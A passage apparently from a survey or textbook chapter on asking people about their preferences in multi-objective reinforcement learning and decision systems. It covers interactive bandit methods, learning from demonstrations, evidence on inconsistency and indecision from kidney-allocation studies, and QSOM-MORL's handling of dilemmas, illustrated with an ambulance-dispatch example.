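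In the third test, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam expressed their own preferences. The researchers had simulated two hours of rush hour under 256 settings for the traffic lights in one of the city's busiest areas. They scored each setting on 11 objectives, such as delays and queues in different directions, and removed the dominated ones, which left 75. The experts could stop whenever they were satisfied. Both preferred ranking, which took them 8 and 12 questions, compared with 22 and 20 for pairwise choices. Each expert finished each method within about six minutes.

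The two experts reached the same setting when they ranked and different settings when they made pairwise choices. For at least one of them, then, the traffic-light setting depended on the type of question. With only two people and no independent measure of what they wanted, the test can't show which result was right, but it does show that the choice of question type can influence the outcome.

### Asking while the system is in use

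The Amsterdam experts chose from existing settings. A system that is still learning what each option does must also decide when to ask people about their preferences. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) give the example of an ambulance service that tries one dispatch strategy after another to find the best. They treat this as a "multi-armed bandit", a problem in which a system repeatedly picks from a fixed list of options and gets slightly different results each time. The results matter even during learning, because real patients are waiting for the ambulances.

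Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé (2017) introduced the first method for this problem, interactive Thompson sampling, in *Interactive Thompson Sampling for Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandits*. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the system randomly guesses how good each option is, favoring likelier values, and uses the option with the best guess. It therefore tries options that might be excellent and soon stops trying those that are clearly poor. The interactive version also guesses the user's weights. It needed about as many trials as a good single-objective method, but only if the user's preferences were a weighted sum of the objectives.

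The successor, Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), drops that condition. At each step it makes two separate guesses about the options' results and two about the utility function, which it models with a Gaussian process. If both pairs of guesses point to the same option, the system uses it and asks nothing. If they point to different options, it may ask the user to choose between them, unless one option dominates the other or their results so far do not differ by a statistically significant amount. The system asks fewer questions as the guesses come to agree.

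Roijers and colleagues compared the two methods on five options, including one with results of (0.4, 0.4) and others with (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The simulated user's utility was the product of the two results, so the balanced option was best, but no weighted sum selects it, just as none selects E. GUTS learned to use the balanced option, while the older method kept losing utility.

They also limited how often the user would answer. In problems with 20 options and two objectives, they measured the total utility lost over 500 trials by not always using the best option. When the user could answer after every trial, GUTS lost 17 percent more than a system given the utility function from the start. When GUTS had to wait 20 trials between questions, it asked only about 15 percent as many questions and lost 41 percent more than that system, or about a fifth more than when the user could answer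 after every trial. All the users were simulated, and the averages come from just five randomly generated problems.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who is harmed by it. Answering fewer questions saves the authority's members time, but patients spend more days under the wrong policy. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) set separate limits on the number of questions and trials and plan when to use each. Their method was significantly more likely to find the best option than methods that ask at fixed intervals.

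### Learning from demonstrations and then asking

When nobody has written the objectives down as rewards, Peschl and colleagues' method, MORAL, learns them from recordings of different experts' behavior. For each expert, a program learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the system's, while the system learns to make its actions indistinguishable from the expert's. MORAL uses what the program has learned as that expert's reward function. The system then trains on a weighted sum of these functions. It regularly shows someone two of its recent runs, asks which they prefer, and updates the weights with the Bradley-Terry model.

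In one test, a simulated robot had to divide its time between fighting a fire and leading six lost people to safety. The engineers wrote the reward for fighting the fire, and the system learned the reward for saving people from 50 demonstrations. A program answered the system's questions by choosing the run that saved more people or, in a tie, the one with more firefighting. After ten answers, the robot was saving everyone but neglecting the fire. After 25, it saved an average of 5.76 people and scored 40 on firefighting. After 1,000 answers, a method that learns one combined reward from comparisons alone saved an average of 5.62 people and scored 12 on firefighting.

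The fortyfold difference in questions overstates MORAL's advantage, because the other method had neither the demonstrations nor the engineers' reward, both of which somebody would have to supply in practice. A fairer test of the questions themselves compared well-chosen pairs with random ones. With well-chosen pairs, more answers helped MORAL match the desired priorities, but with random pairs it matched them less well after 50 answers than after 25.

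Another test used a delivery robot and demonstrations from two demonstrators, one who helped people and one who cleaned floors. Both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then gave 25 hostile answers that always favoured the run with more broken vases. The robot still broke fewer and fewer vases, because the rewards from both sets of demonstrations discouraged breakage and so did any mixture of them.

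Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious answers, provided that all the demonstrators behave safely. It also limits what an honest decision-maker can change. If every dispatcher who supplied demonstrations neglected the same remote valley, the chair could not correct this by answering questions, so whoever picks the demonstrators has some of the power that the questions were supposed to return to her. MORAL also asks only about runs the current policy has produced, so she can't express a preference for something the system has never tried. They acknowledge that this may leave the system with a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

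### A mathematical limit on the number of questions

Experiments like these show how many questions one method needed on one problem. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, prove a more general result. They assume that the system has an accurate model of its environment, that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, and that the user always answers correctly unless two policies are too close to tell apart. Under these assumptions, the number of questions needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

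The method first finds the best policy for each objective and asks the user to pick a favourite as the benchmark. It then estimates how much the user values other policies relative to the benchmark. In the ambulance example, A and D are each the best policy for one objective. Someone with an urban weight of 0.45 values D at 72 points and A at 62.5, so D becomes the benchmark and the ratio of A's value to D's is about 0.87. Only one urban weight gives that ratio, so the system can calculate the weight from the ratio.

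The system can find the ratio by offering A against a weakened version of D, such as D on some days and no service on the others. Each answer roughly halves the range of possible ratios, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If every ratio takes ten answers, two objectives need about 11 questions and nine need about 88, far fewer than the 43,758 weight settings in a grid for nine objectives. But Shao and colleagues assume that the system can do nothing and score zero. For a navigation app this means staying at home, but for an ambulance service it means running no ambulances, and few people could calmly compare a slow service with a good one that stops running every eighth day.

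Shao and colleagues also consider how to describe a policy in a question. A single run can mislead, because a policy that is always mediocre may look better or worse than one that alternates between good and bad days, depending on which day the user sees. They therefore describe each policy with a few runs, at most one more than the number of objectives, and give the probability of each. For example, a traveler might compare a train that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise.

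The runs have to match the policy's average results but don't have to include its worst day, so an authority with a daily standard would need to see the bad days separately.

### Steering the search with a favourite

Recent methods use the answers to direct training, mostly on simulated robots. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a method that learns preferences during training and uses them to steer several parallel searches. Li and Guo (2024) had circulated an earlier version under the same title. Their *Supplementary Materials* show the preferred policies on four robot tasks with two objectives each, usually forward speed and energy use. Questions save the most effort when there are too many objectives to show on a simple graph, so these tasks can't show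 how well the method would work where people need it most.

In his master's thesis, Zeng tried a simpler approach. After each round of training, the user picks a favourite policy, and the system searches only for policies that improve on it. The method reached good policies faster than ordinary ones when an artificial user cared mainly about one objective, but it could get stuck.

In the ambulance example, suppose the two best policies found early in training are one that reaches 75 percent of urban calls and 50 percent of rural ones, and another that reaches 58 and 62 percent. A chair with an urban weight of 0.45 slightly prefers the first. The search can still find B and E, which beat that policy in both areas, but it can't find C, the policy she would like best, because C reaches only 70 percent of urban calls. Zeng's method does let users go back to older options outside the current range.

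### Policies and preferences that people can read

People can give more useful answers if they understand what they are comparing. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses policies simple enough for people to follow and describes each one by a short list of attributes, which can include how intuitive it is or how easily a person could step in. The system alternates between asking about existing policies and producing new ones through evolutionary search, and it never asks about a policy that is worse than another on every attribute. In two test environments, it matched users' preferences better than other methods and needed fewer questions. These preferences were synthetic, though, and real people may disagree about which policies deserve a high score for "intuitive".

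*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model of the person readable. Its method comes from general optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. It turns pairwise choices into a decision tree by looking for the threshold on one objective that best separates the options people chose from the ones they rejected.

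Suppose the chair has preferred E to B, C to B, E to C, and B to A. Splitting the policies at 65 percent of rural calls puts E and C above the line and A and B below it, which captures the first two preferences but not the other two. Among the policies above the line, a second split at 75 percent of urban calls separates E from C. The chair can read the result as "at least 65 percent rural, then at least 75 percent urban" and object if that isn't what she meant, which would be hard to do with a Gaussian process.

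On artificial test problems, the tree found the most preferred solution more often than two leading alternatives, although its final set of solutions was slightly worse on average. Of the 20 or so interactive methods that Quadt and colleagues reviewed, only a few chose questions by how informative the answer was likely to be. Most used random pairs, a varied selection, or the solutions that looked best so far.

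### Questions about the objectives themselves

So far the system has mostly had scores for each objective and has needed to learn only how much each objective matters. In other recent work, it has to learn the scores too. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that supplies the weights and asks a teacher to compare two short pieces of behaviour under them. For the ambulances, the question might be, "If rural calls made up 70 percent of what matters, which of these two hours went better?" The system uses the answers to train a separate reward for each objective, and so learns how to measure good service. It can't learn whether the teacher agrees with the 70 percent, because the question tells the teacher to assume it.

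*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses several teachers with different priorities. The system first explores widely to collect varied behaviour, then regularly asks each teacher to compare pairs of clips and trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers. At the same time, it trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. Stakeholders receive the whole set and choose a compromise themselves, which brings back all the problems of presenting a menu.

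Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a simulated moon lander, a hopping robot, a running robot and a robot arm that closes a drawer. It came closer than rival methods to the performance of a system that had access to the true rewards. Choosing the clips carefully helped LEMUR only a little, whereas MORAL had depended on it. LEMUR's early exploration may explain the difference, because it produces a varied collection of clips, and even random pairs from such a collection are quite informative.

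The teachers were sets of weights, and the system asked each one to judge clips using weights slightly different from its own. A formula can do that exactly, but a paramedic who normally puts crew safety first can't reliably answer as someone who cares about it 5 percent less. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique et al., 2026) also used synthetic teachers, which judged behaviour by a measure of overall welfare that rewards both efficiency and equal treatment. Its method learned policies that balanced the two, even when the teachers' answers were imperfect.

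*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* questions the assumption that people must choose at all. It allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. Other methods usually discard the last answer as a failure. Here it is evidence that each option is better in some way that matters to the person. The model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities, much as the Bradley-Terry model does. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's lead on each. The scores are:

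first better: (d₁ + d₂)/2

second better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2

equally good: α

can't be compared: γ|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β

The numbers α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. If we divide the percentage differences by 5 and set α and γ to 0.5 and β to 0, someone comparing C with B says 73 percent of the time that the two can't be compared. The same person picks B over F, which is worse on both objectives, 77 percent of the time.

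The paper also proves that any model with these basic properties is harder to fit than the ordinary one. The fitting procedure may settle on a poor solution, so engineers should repeat it from several starting points. They must also specify the number of objectives.

If the chair says she can't compare C with B, the system learns that the two differ on something she cares about, but not how she would trade it off. It can keep both policies on the frontier, but it shouldn't treat her answer as a sign that she finds them equally good. She may want to hear from the villages first, or leave the choice to a vote.

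## Limits on effort and consistency in people's answers

If the chair of the health authority never made a mistake, two answers would be enough to find the ambulance policy she likes best, but real decision-makers get tired, hesitate and contradict themselves. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from studies that ask members of the public which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Like the chair, the people in these studies must choose whom to help at someone else's expense.

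### What answering costs

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people 60 kidney transplant questions a day on ten days over two weeks. Each question listed a few facts about two fictional patients, such as the years of life a transplant would add and how long each had waited. People typically answered in five or six seconds, but only 17 of the 30 people in the first study and 29 of the 82 in the second answered all 600 questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, planned only five sessions of 60 questions and paid $12 an hour. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 132 finished.

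People abandon online surveys for many reasons, so these figures only roughly measure the burden. But a public consultation that lost people at this rate would mostly record the views of people with spare time.

Asking fewer questions saves time but doesn't make each one easier. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys. Many thought that weighting each fact best described their method, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much.

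Some also found the choices upsetting, although the patients were fictional. One person picked a patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math" so that nobody would have to feel guilty. However, 17 of the 20 called for caution and substantial human oversight, so people may want a human to make these decisions but not want to make them themselves.

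The chair chooses between percentages, which is probably less distressing than choosing between two patients. But the plain-language page about each policy is meant to remind her who will wait for an ambulance, so even a careful process can't remove all the distress. The authority can keep sessions short and have several members share the decision.

### How often people contradict themselves

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six questions in every session, swapping the patients' positions and reordering the facts so that people would be less likely to recognise the questions. Three were easy and three were contested. In one contested question, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work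 afterwards.

In the second study, people departed from their usual answer less than 1 percent of the time on easy questions and 12 to 14 percent of the time on contested ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis answered every question the same way each time. Keswani and colleagues found similar rates, 6 to 20 percent depending on the question, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

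The contested questions are a better guide to how the chair would behave than the easy ones. In two of the three easy questions, every fact that differed favoured the same patient, so the other patient was dominated, and a system that works from a frontier would never ask about such a pair. Methods that choose the question whose answer is hardest to predict also tend to pick close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about a person's priorities, but that people also answer them least consistently.

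Suppose the chair prefers C to B on Monday and B to C on Thursday. This could happen for at least five reasons, and the system should respond differently to each.

| Reason | What happened | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | She pressed the wrong button | Ask again |
| Indecision | She couldn't decide, but had to pick one | Let her say so, and ask why |
| Context | On Monday she was thinking of winter, when country roads close | Put the season in the question |
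| Change of mind | On Wednesday a paramedic persuaded her | Use the later answer |
| Values still forming | She had never weighed city against countryside before | Help her think before relying on her answers |

### Slips, and the price of correcting them

Accidental button presses seem to explain little of the inconsistency in people's answers about kidney patients. If people often pressed the wrong button, they would have done so on the easy questions too. In the second study, they had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, which suggests hesitation more than carelessness. For the two patients described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

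A tired committee could still make plenty of slips. Suppose the chair answers wrongly 10 percent of the time, at random, and the system needs two answers from her: C over B, and C over D. The chance that both are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

If the system asks each question three times and takes the majority, it gets the right result when all three replies are right or only one is wrong:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

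The chance of getting both right is then 0.972 × 0.972, or about 94 percent, but the chair has answered six questions instead of two. Asking each question five times raises the chance to 98 percent but takes ten questions, so the last four questions raise it much less than the four before them.

The system can save some of this effort by asking a third time only when the first two replies differ. This always gives the same result as taking the majority of three replies, and the chair answers 4.4 questions on average. Repetition helps much less when two policies seem nearly equal to her. If she picks her real favourite only 60 percent of the time, the majority of three replies is right 65 percent of the time.

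These figures assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the chair has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding each question, perhaps by taking a column of late calls for calls reached in time, and that she repeats the same mistake whenever she sees that question. Her three replies will then agree even when they are wrong, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. The chance of two right answers stays at 81 percent however often the system asks.

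Repeating the question can even make the result less accurate. If a slanted description leads the chair to the wrong policy 60 percent of the time, the majority of three answers will be wrong about 65 percent of the time. The engineers have to reword the question or show the figures in another form. They can also ask her to explain in her own words what she has just chosen.

Choosing questions adaptively, in light of earlier answers, can help even when people make random errors. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared adaptive and random questioning on simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. When these people knew what they wanted but sometimes answered wrongly, the better of two adaptive methods learned faster than random questioning, even with a lot of noise.

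### Indecision

Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how highly that person rated the two patients in a question. The closer the ratings, the more often the person gave different answers to the same question. The number of facts on which the patients differed did not explain this inconsistency. The studies can't prove that close calls cause it, but a person who is torn may well pick one patient today and the other tomorrow, simply because they have to choose.

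In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other could choose to "flip a coin" instead, and they did so for 30 percent of their answers.

The survey results contradict analysts' frequent assumption that undecided people choose at random when they have to answer. In the group that could opt for a coin flip, splitting the flips evenly between the patients gives the more popular patient 77 percent of the votes, and dropping the flips gives 89 percent. In the group that had to choose a patient, the more popular one got 83 percent, and both differences from that figure were statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70 percent of the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient when they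 had no coin, so they did lean one way, but the survey recorded a slight lean as a full vote.

Forcing people to choose can produce a rule that few of them want. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. A system trained on the forced answers would allocate the kidney based on a difference of one drink a week.

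A second study looked for the causes of indecision, with 132 people in each group and 40 questions per person. The researchers fitted several models to the answers of the 106 people who had used the coin at least once. For 27 percent of them, the best model was one in which people flip the coin because the patients are too similar. For 21 percent, it was one in which people flip the coin because both patients seem highly deserving. A model in which people decide only if one patient is better in every way was not the best for anyone. A neural network, which does not explain indecision, was the best for another 28 percent. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers, so these results are not a reliable way to tell why any one person was undecided.

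It is simpler to let the chair say that she can't decide and then ask her why. If B and C seem equally good to her, the authority could choose between them on cost. If both seem unacceptable, the engineers should search for other policies. If she doesn't want to bear the responsibility alone, the full authority should vote. The system shouldn't treat her indecision as a sign that the choice is unimportant. As Boerstler and colleagues note, the choice matters to the patients even when the decision-maker is indifferent. Under C, an ambulance reaches one in five rural patients in time who would have waited too long under B.

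### Answers that depend on context

Some people look inconsistent only because the system's model of them is too simple. In the interviews, two people said that a patient's children matter only while the children are young. Another gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were alike in other ways. Half of the 20 participants used cut-offs or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum, and one treated a patient with one dependent the same as a patient with two. Each of these rules makes sense, but a program that fits one fixed weight to each fact would treat some of the answers they produce as errors.

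Missing information has a similar effect. Four people wanted to know more about the patients before choosing, and said the extra facts might change their choice. Someone who guesses the missing facts differently each time will give different answers to what looks like the same question.

If the chair's answers differ because she is thinking of winter on Monday and summer on Thursday, asking her again won't help. The engineers should show her the two answers side by side and ask why they differ. If the season explains the difference, they can ask about winter and summer separately, and perhaps find a policy for each. If her answer changed only because C came first on Monday, the difference is a framing effect and they should disregard it.

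Choosing questions carefully can't make up for a model that omits part of how a person decides. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who relied on facts the system didn't have, or for whom the importance of one fact depended on another. The more the system's model left out, the less it gained from choosing its questions, until it did about as well with random ones.

### Changes of mind

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while explaining their opinion. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but then used those hours as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. Keswani and colleagues treat such changes as learning. If the chair switches from B to C after hearing from the villages, the consultation has served its purpose.

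A system that averages her old and new answers could pick a policy she has never wanted. Suppose her urban weight was 0.70 before the meeting, which selects B, and is 0.30 afterwards, which selects D. The average is 0.50, which selects C.

A person's latest answer may reflect a change of mind or just fatigue, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the answers alone. Giving recent answers more weight may therefore not help. Keswani and colleagues had up to five sessions of data on each person and still found the reasons for change hard to identify, so they recommend asking people to explain themselves. The engineers could record the date of each answer and the chair's reason for any reversal, then ask her again about earlier choices that the same reason might affect.

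Adaptive questioning works less well when it builds on outdated answers. In the simulations, people changed their priorities partway through. With five facts per option and a change after ten questions, the better adaptive method usually recovered within about 20 more questions. With ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning over the remaining questions, and sometimes did worse.

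### Values formed while answering

All the methods so far assume that the chair already has a view for the system to find. Psychologists have long argued that in unfamiliar situations people often construct their preferences as they choose, in which case the chair's first answers are attempts to form a view.

Keswani and colleagues found that the 196 people who gave the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer facts over several sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case the earlier answers are. The study didn't measure fatigue, so it can't tell which explanation is right. Giving people a rest might help, because those who were merely tired should go back to using more facts, while those who had formed a view should not.

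Another 153 people kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Models trained on their individual answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the most consistent group. Choosing better questions may not help much, because adaptive methods lost nearly all their advantage in the simulations when people's weights varied from one question to the next. It would be wiser to treat the first questions as practice and have them cover a wide range of options.

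A conversation may help people form a view. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a language-model chat system to do this and tested it with 30 people in two studies. In the first, 21 people watched a simulated agent that owned one of four neighbouring orchards and could pick apples in any of them. They judged whether it treated the other three owners respectfully and explained a few of their judgements in their own words. The system then suggested what their reasons might have in common and offered other things to consider, such as whether the agent stole apples or picked up rubbish. People could accept or reject these ideas and revise their earlier explanations. Finally, the system asked about behaviour it could not yet classify confidently.

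The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, each person judged 50 new examples. The system predicted these judgements with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a version that used only people's first explanations and 50 percent for guessing. People meant quite different things by respect. They relied on 12 different features of the agent's behaviour, and only one pair of people used the same set. In the second study, nine people taught the system how a self-driving car should choose in unavoidable accidents.

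Blair and colleagues attribute the improvement to reflection, but the full system also had more answers to learn from, which could explain part of the gain. The suggestions could also have shaped people's views. Somebody who had never thought about rubbish might start to count it once the system mentioned it, and the system would then predict that person's later judgements better because it had influenced them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also presents a two-way dialogue in which language models help users clarify their preferences and turn them into rewards. When one program does both, it is hard to tell whether it clarified users' preferences or changed them. A fairer test would give some people a conversation without suggestions, then ask everyone again a week later.

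### Whether inconsistency undermines the case for asking

One of Boerstler and colleagues' results suggests that it hardly matters whom the authority asks. They trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed about 80 percent of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73 to 75 percent of the time. On these figures, people agree with themselves only about six percentage points more often than with a stranger.

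The comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, that person's models agreed only about 88 percent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule. The models used to compare strangers contained less random error because they drew on all of each person's sessions. The average also hides large disagreements. The two least similar people agreed on only about half of the pairs, which is no better than chance.

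The usual reply to the objection that people answer inconsistently is that a designer's weights also come from a person. An engineer who sets the urban weight at 0.6 on Tuesday, which selects B, might have set it at 0.5 on Thursday, which selects C. The system looks consistent only because the engineer chose the weight once and the software applies it every day.

This reply shows that designers aren't necessarily the more reliable source, but it doesn't prove that they are equally unreliable. The kidney studies tested members of the public with no stake in the outcome. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or patients might waver for different reasons or to a different degree, and the same could be true of engineers. A professional who has thought about ambulances for years may well give steadier answers, but steady answers can still be unfair, as when a dispatcher always neglects the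 same valley.

The reply is also not a reason to ask anyone. If all the answers were noise, tossing a coin would work just as well and would spare the authority the effort and distress. The authority is asked because it has the right to decide, but that right gives little legitimacy to a slip or a guess made under pressure. Its members must reach a decision they would stand by after seeing their conflicting answers. A small body with time to reconsider can do this more easily than thousands of people who each answer a survey once.

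People's answers don't have to be completely consistent either, because conflicting answers do no harm if they all lead to the same policy. But if the answers put the chair's urban weight between 0.50 and 0.70, they don't settle the choice between B and C. At the midpoint, 0.60, B would score less than half a point higher than C, so the engineers should tell the authority that the choice is still open.

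## Deciding in advance when there is no time to ask

The chair of the health authority can take a night to decide between B and C. Some choices must be made too quickly for that, and others are too numerous for anyone to make them all.

A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds. In that time a passenger might look up and read a question, but she could hardly weigh a pedestrian's life against her own. Extra staff wouldn't help, because the limit is how fast one person can think. In other cases, the problem is the number of decisions. Suppose the software that runs a city's electricity grid meets 10,000 dilemmas a day and a person needs two minutes for each. That would take 333 hours of work a day, which requires 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The city could hire them, but they would often disagree, so two households in the same position could get different answers.

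In both cases the decision-maker has to leave a standing instruction. A broad instruction covers every call, as when the health authority chooses an ambulance policy once and the dispatcher follows it from then on. A narrower one covers one kind of situation, such as "when the pass is icy, keep one ambulance in the valley". Broad instructions take less work, but people choose them by looking at averages and may dislike the result in a particular case. Narrow ones fit better, but somebody has to think of the situations in advance.

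### How QSOM-MORL finds a dilemma

People don't have to imagine every situation beforehand if the system asks when it first encounters a hard one. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) presents a method of this kind, QSOM-MORL. The system trains without asking anyone about preferences and, once deployed, identifies which situations its user needs to settle.

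During training, the system has to find actions worth offering. It runs several learners side by side, each with its own weights. With four objectives there are five learners: one weights everything equally, and each of the others gives 0.9 to a single objective and divides the remaining 0.1 among the rest. A learner tries a slightly altered version of an action and keeps the change if the weighted total goes up. Because of the small weights, a learner that favors one objective still keeps changes that improve the others without lowering its own. If a change leaves its main objective at 0.8 and raises the other three from 0.3 to 0.4, the total rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so the learner keeps it.

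An action that has barely been tested can look better than it is by luck. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of his thesis, Chaput imagines a well-tested action that scores 0.8 and 0.7 on two objectives and another that scores 1 and 0.3 after a single try. Choosing between them seems to involve a tradeoff, but if the second action's true scores are 0.75 and 0.3, the first is better on both objectives and the user would be facing a false dilemma. The system therefore always tries whichever action it has tried least in that situation.

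The next step is to make the scores readable. Scores build up during training, so a 6 might be good after a short run and poor after a long one. The system therefore also tracks what each action would have scored if every reward had been perfect, and the actual score can be read as a percentage of that maximum. For example, a 6 is 86 percent of a possible 7 but 55 percent of a possible 11.

The user then sets a threshold for each objective. An action a is acceptable if

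Qₖ(a) / Mₖ(a) ≥ ζₖ for every objective k

where Q is the learned score, M is the score with perfect rewards and ζ is the threshold. Users may give several sets of thresholds, and an action has to pass only one of them. If at least one action passes, the system acts without asking. If none does, the situation counts as a dilemma.

Suppose a household wants at least 60 percent on both comfort and the environment, but would also accept 50 percent on comfort if the environment gets 80. With invented figures, its heating system might face these two evenings:

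| Action | Mild evening: comfort, environment | Cold evening: comfort, environment |
|---|---|---|
| Full heating | 90%, 35% | 85%, 25% |
| Half heating | 65%, 75% | 55%, 65% |
| No heating | 30%, 95% | 10%, 95% |

On the mild evening, half heating passes the first set of thresholds, so the system turns the heating halfway up without asking anyone. On the cold evening, full heating fails on environment, and leaving the heating off fails on comfort. Half heating falls five points short on comfort in the first set and 15 points short on environment in the second. Since no option passes either set, the system asks a person to decide.

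The household picks half heating and describes when the same answer should apply, perhaps between 6 and 11 p.m. when it is freezing outside and the battery is less than a third full. The system stores the answer with that description and, on later evenings that fit it, uses half heating without asking, unless it finds an acceptable action.

### Why people draw the boundaries

Chaput first defined a dilemma, without thresholds, as any situation with more than one action on the frontier. Every situation turned out to be a dilemma under this definition. For example, an action that scores 0.9 on all four objectives doesn't dominate one that scores 0.900001 on the first and zero on the rest, although hardly anyone would need to think about that choice.

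He also tried having the software group similar dilemmas. One method put two situations together only if all five learners classified them the same way, which produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps. Most of the groups came up only once, so the user would have had to answer a new question nearly every fifth step. A second method grouped situations by distance, but it kept creating new groups because early dilemmas were widely scattered. Distance is also a poor guide to what people care about. A minute's difference at two in the morning probably doesn't matter, but a fall in comfort from 50 to 49 percent might matter a great deal to someone who regards 50 as the minimum.

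QSOM-MORL therefore has the user set a lower and an upper limit for every measurement the system takes. People can choose where one situation ends and another begins, but only using what the system measures. If it doesn't record who is at home, a household can't leave one instruction for ordinary evenings and another for when a grandmother is staying.

### The smart-grid simulation

Chaput and colleagues tested the method on a simulated local electricity grid. Each agent ran a building and decided how much energy to take from its own battery, the local grid and the national grid. The four objectives were well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

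In 10,000 steps, the system asked its user 42 questions, most of them near the beginning. At two minutes each, these would take 84 minutes to answer, compared with 333 hours if the user had to answer at every step. The five learners proposed 45 actions at each step. Removing the dominated ones left 16 on average, and removing near-duplicates left a menu of four. The system treated two actions as duplicates only if all their settings differed by less than 3 percent. Actions with nearly equal scores but different settings both stayed on the menu, so similar scores did not hide differences in behaviour.

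Each question was a large one, however. The simulation took 11 measurements, so the user had 22 limits to set as well as an action to choose. Narrow ranges would have made the number of questions soar. If situations were spread evenly and a range covered half of each scale, it would catch only one situation in 2,048:

0.5¹¹ ≈ 0.05%

A range covering 90 percent of each scale would include 31 percent of situations. A user who wants to answer few questions has to set most of the limits very wide, so the stored action applies to many situations the user hasn't considered.

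The only user was one of the authors, who knew what every slider did. Chaput writes that he lacked the time and resources for a panel of ordinary users. The count of 42 therefore shows that a well-informed person can cover thousands of steps with a few dozen answers, but not whether that person would stand by those answers in all the situations they covered, or whether anyone else could use the sliders.

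Some of the dilemmas may have resulted from poor training. To check the training, Chaput and colleagues gave the system 20 random sets of weights and scored the resulting policies. Every policy did almost perfectly on at least one objective, but the environmental scores were all around 0.2 out of 1. The researchers say exploration could have been better. If a household required at least 50 percent on the environment, such a system might report one dilemma after another, even where a better-trained system would have found an acceptable action.

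The low score could be due to poor training or to a lack of clean energy on the grid. The thresholds are percentages of a perfect score, which may be out of reach for any action when clean energy is scarce. Engineers could find out by training the system for the environment alone. If the score rose to 0.7, the earlier training had missed good actions. If it stayed at 0.2, the household's threshold would be unachievable, and the household should see what is possible before setting one. Chaput warns, however, that people who know what the machine can do may lower their expectations to match.

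The method makes these failures hard to notice later because it stops learning new actions once it goes into service and doesn't ask about dilemmas that already have stored answers. A household that has told the system to accept half heating won't find out that more training would have given it a warmer room with the same emissions. After any retraining, the engineers should therefore run the stored dilemmas again and delete the instructions that are no longer needed.

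### Choosing a rule for every case

QSOM-MORL can store an answer for a kind of situation only after encountering it once, and in a car that first encounter could be fatal. The car therefore needs instructions that cover crashes it has never been in. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose that passengers choose the car's priorities before setting off. An "altruistic" setting protects other people first, an "egoistic" one protects the passengers, and an "impartial" one counts everybody equally. A passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for example when there is a child on board.

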